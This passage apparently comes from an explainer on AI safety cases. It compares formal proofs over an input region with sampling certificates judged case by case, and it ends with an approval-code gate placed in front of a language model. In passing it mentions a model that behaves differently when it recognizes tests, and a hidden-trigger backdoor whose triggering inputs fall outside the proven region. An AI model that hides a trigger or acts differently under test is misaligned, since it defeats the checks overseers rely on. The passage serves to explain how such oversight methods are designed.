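| The model is the one that was analyzed | Needed | Needed |
| The draws are independent | Needed | Not needed |
| Real inputs resemble the draws | Needed | Not needed inside the region |
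| Nobody chooses inputs to cause a failure | Needed | Not needed inside the region |
| The model behaves the same under test | Needed | Not needed inside the region |
| Someone can recognize a failure | A judge is enough | Requires a formal definition |

A proof covers a set of inputs called the "region". Inside the region, it rules out even failures that an attacker would look for. A model cannot evade the proof by recognizing tests, because the proof covers every input in the region, whether or not it looks like a test.

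A proof guarantees nothing about inputs outside the region it covers. In the hidden-trigger example, every input that contained the trigger was outside that region. FAME's proofs for traffic signs cover only small pixel changes, so they do not apply to a sign with a large sticker on it. Sampling can cover a wider region than a verifier can handle, but its guarantee is only statistical.

A proof also covers only the property that someone wrote down. "The output is still *approve*" is easy to state as a formula, but nobody has a formula for "this answer would help someone build a weapon". Sampling can still test for such a property because a judge can assess the answers one at a time, though the result then depends on the judge's error rate.

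A developer can use both methods in the same safety case. Suppose a language model may act on a request only if a simple program finds a valid approval code. The program may be small enough for a verifier to prove that it blocks every request without a valid code. The developer can then sample requests that carry a valid code and have a judge look for harmful answers. The proof supports the premise that condition S holds whenever the model acts, and the certificate gives an upper bound on how often the model does harm when it acts.
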